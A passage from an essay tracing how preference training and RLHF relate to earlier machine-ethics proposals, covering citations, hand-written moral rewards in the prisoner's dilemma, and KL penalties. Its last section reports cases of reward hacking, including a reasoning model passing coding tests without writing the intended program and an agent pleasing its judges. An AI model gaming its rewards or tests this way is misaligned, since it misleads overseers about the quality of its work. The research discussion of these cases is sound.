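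Later researchers have tried to strengthen or simplify the constraint, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of their methods. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO reaches a similar goal by supervised learning. The paper's own method trades off reward against cost during text generation, without changing the language model. That makes it closer to the orchestrator and to the classifiers that steered game-playing agents. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, like the weight that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculated to be large enough to guarantee ethical behavior.

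### Who cited whom

Despite these resemblances, the citations do not support the idea that preference training grew out of machine ethics. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues cites neither Armstrong's paper on value selection nor the hidden-reward proposal. It could not have cited the published versions of ethics shaping and the orchestrator, which came later.

Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as papers on learning from preferences by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they collect comparisons much as Aaron Wilson and colleagues did in 2012. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives a similar history. By 2016, researchers had used preferences to learn policies directly, to learn models of the preferences themselves, and to learn reward functions. Christiano and colleagues extended this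 work to deep neural networks. Research on learning from preferences was therefore under way before Armstrong described his problem in 2015, so the machine-ethics proposals did not anticipate it.

The KL penalty has a separate origin. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow 2017 and 2019 papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music generation and dialogue. The first appeared before the published version of ethics shaping. The InstructGPT paper credits RLHF to Christiano and colleagues and to a 2020 paper on summaries by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues. It describes its aim as making models act according to the user's intention, which is narrower than making them act ethically.

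Safe RLHF developed from research on constrained reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues cite neither Abel and colleagues nor the orchestrator paper. For the use of fixed weights, they cite the 1999 paper on reward shaping by Ng and colleagues, although subtracting a weighted cost from the reward is not the kind of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

The lack of citations was mutual. Neither Wu and Lin nor the 2018 version of the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues cites the 2017 paper on human preferences, although that paper dealt with rewards that designers cannot write down.

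The two groups of researchers were connected through people and shared concerns. Christiano and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on cooperative IRL, as well as TAMER and COACH. Two of COACH's developers, MacGlashan and Littman, had proposed the hidden-reward agent with Abel. Christiano and colleagues, Wu and Lin, and Noothigattu and colleagues all cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose authors include Christiano and Dario Amodei. Researchers can absorb ideas without citing them, but in the documented history the two groups shared some concerns and tools and mostly worked separately.

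### What each approach lacked

The machine-ethics proposals lacked data that people could easily supply for complicated behavior. Abel and colleagues assumed that an answer settling the ethical question was available, Wu and Lin needed records of people in the same states as the agent, and Noothigattu and colleagues needed whole games played acceptably. People can compare two responses without producing a good one or stating a principle. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience.

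The proposals also lacked pretrained networks, which may have mattered more. In Pac-Man, the designers specified the number of ghosts eaten as a feature for IRL. Nobody could list every feature that makes a response cruel, misleading or dangerous. A reward model built from a language model starts with a useful representation of the text and can learn from labels which parts of that representation matter to people. It still makes many mistakes. The cost models of Dai and colleagues ranked only about three quarters of response pairs correctly.

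Pretrained networks also ease the problem of norms about the past. A language model receives the earlier conversation as input, and its reward model can receive it too. If the assistant made the user a promise ten messages ago, the state already contains that fact, so nobody has to design a separate memory for it. The reward model must still learn that the promise matters. Researchers have not always used this ability; Dai and colleagues trained and tested their models only on single-exchange conversations.

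The proposals also used little data from people, since the researchers or their programs supplied the rewards and the example behavior. Their largest environments were small games, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used a model with 774 million parameters and tens of thousands of human choices. Those choices were still not moral ones, because labelers in the text experiments were picking cheerful stories and convenient summaries.

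Unlike the earlier proposals, standard preference training usually has no term that stands for ethics. A response may score well because it is honest, polite or simply easy to check, and one cannot tell which from the score. Knoks and Slavkovik require a separate moral reward, so they would have no basis for calling such a model's behavior moral. The cost model in Safe RLHF comes closer to a moral reward, but its 14 categories concern harm, and a harmless response can still be unfair or disloyal.

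Ecoffet and Lehman's agents also had explicit credences in different moral theories, so a designer could see and change how much influence each theory had. In a reward model, the influence of a moral view depends on which labelers the developer hired, what instructions they received and how often the relevant cases came up. These choices matter just as much as explicit credences but are much harder to find in the finished network.

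Most importantly, the earlier agents planned for what would happen after they acted. The robot in Grab a Milk, for example, took the next several babies into account when choosing its route. Labelers who compare two pieces of advice do not see what the user does with it. If a response leads to harm a week later, the reward model reflects that harm only if the labeler foresaw it. Trainers using TAMER also had to anticipate later consequences, though in Tetris they could see the board.

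### Hand-written moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi fine-tune a language model with explicit, hand-written moral rewards instead of preference data. They object that the values in preference data are implicit and hard to see. The model plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect.

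One reward represents deontology and penalizes the model for defecting against a player who cooperated on the previous move. Another represents utilitarianism and adds both players' payoffs. To see how they differ, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

| Model's choice | Other player's choice | Model's payoff | Utilitarian reward |
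|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

A selfish model does better in each round by defecting, whatever the other player does. A model with the utilitarian reward does better by cooperating, even with a player who always defects. The deontological reward depends on the other player's previous move. If that player has just defected, the model isn't penalized for defecting. This simple norm works because the model's input includes the previous move.

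Tennant and colleagues found that this training could make a model give up a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other games of the same general kind. So hand-written moral rewards can change how a pretrained language model acts, which nobody could have tested when Abel and colleagues made their proposal. These games differ greatly from open conversation, where no table lists the payoffs and someone would have to recognize what counts as defection.

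### When models exploit their reward

An explicit reward has the advantage of being readable, but a model can exploit any reward that differs from what its designers want. The Pong agent and the copied summaries are early examples with learned rewards. A recent example, reported in 2026, is the driving agent that learned to sacrifice itself to please its human judges.

Developers of large models have continued to find that models can exploit flaws in how they are rewarded. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it avoided neural reward models when it trained an early version of R1 on reasoning, because such models can be exploited in large-scale reinforcement learning. It used fixed checks on the answers instead, but these can be exploited too. OpenAI reported the same year that a reasoning model in training had sometimes found ways to pass coding tests without writing the program the tests were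 meant to check.

A KL penalty limits this kind of behavior only indirectly. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment with an artificial reward for positive text, policies that moved further from the reference model earned more reward but wrote less natural text. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, lets the policy exploit more of the reward model's mistakes, but raising it keeps the policy from improving much on the reference model. Because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, it may penalize an unusually kind response as much as an unusually manipulative one.
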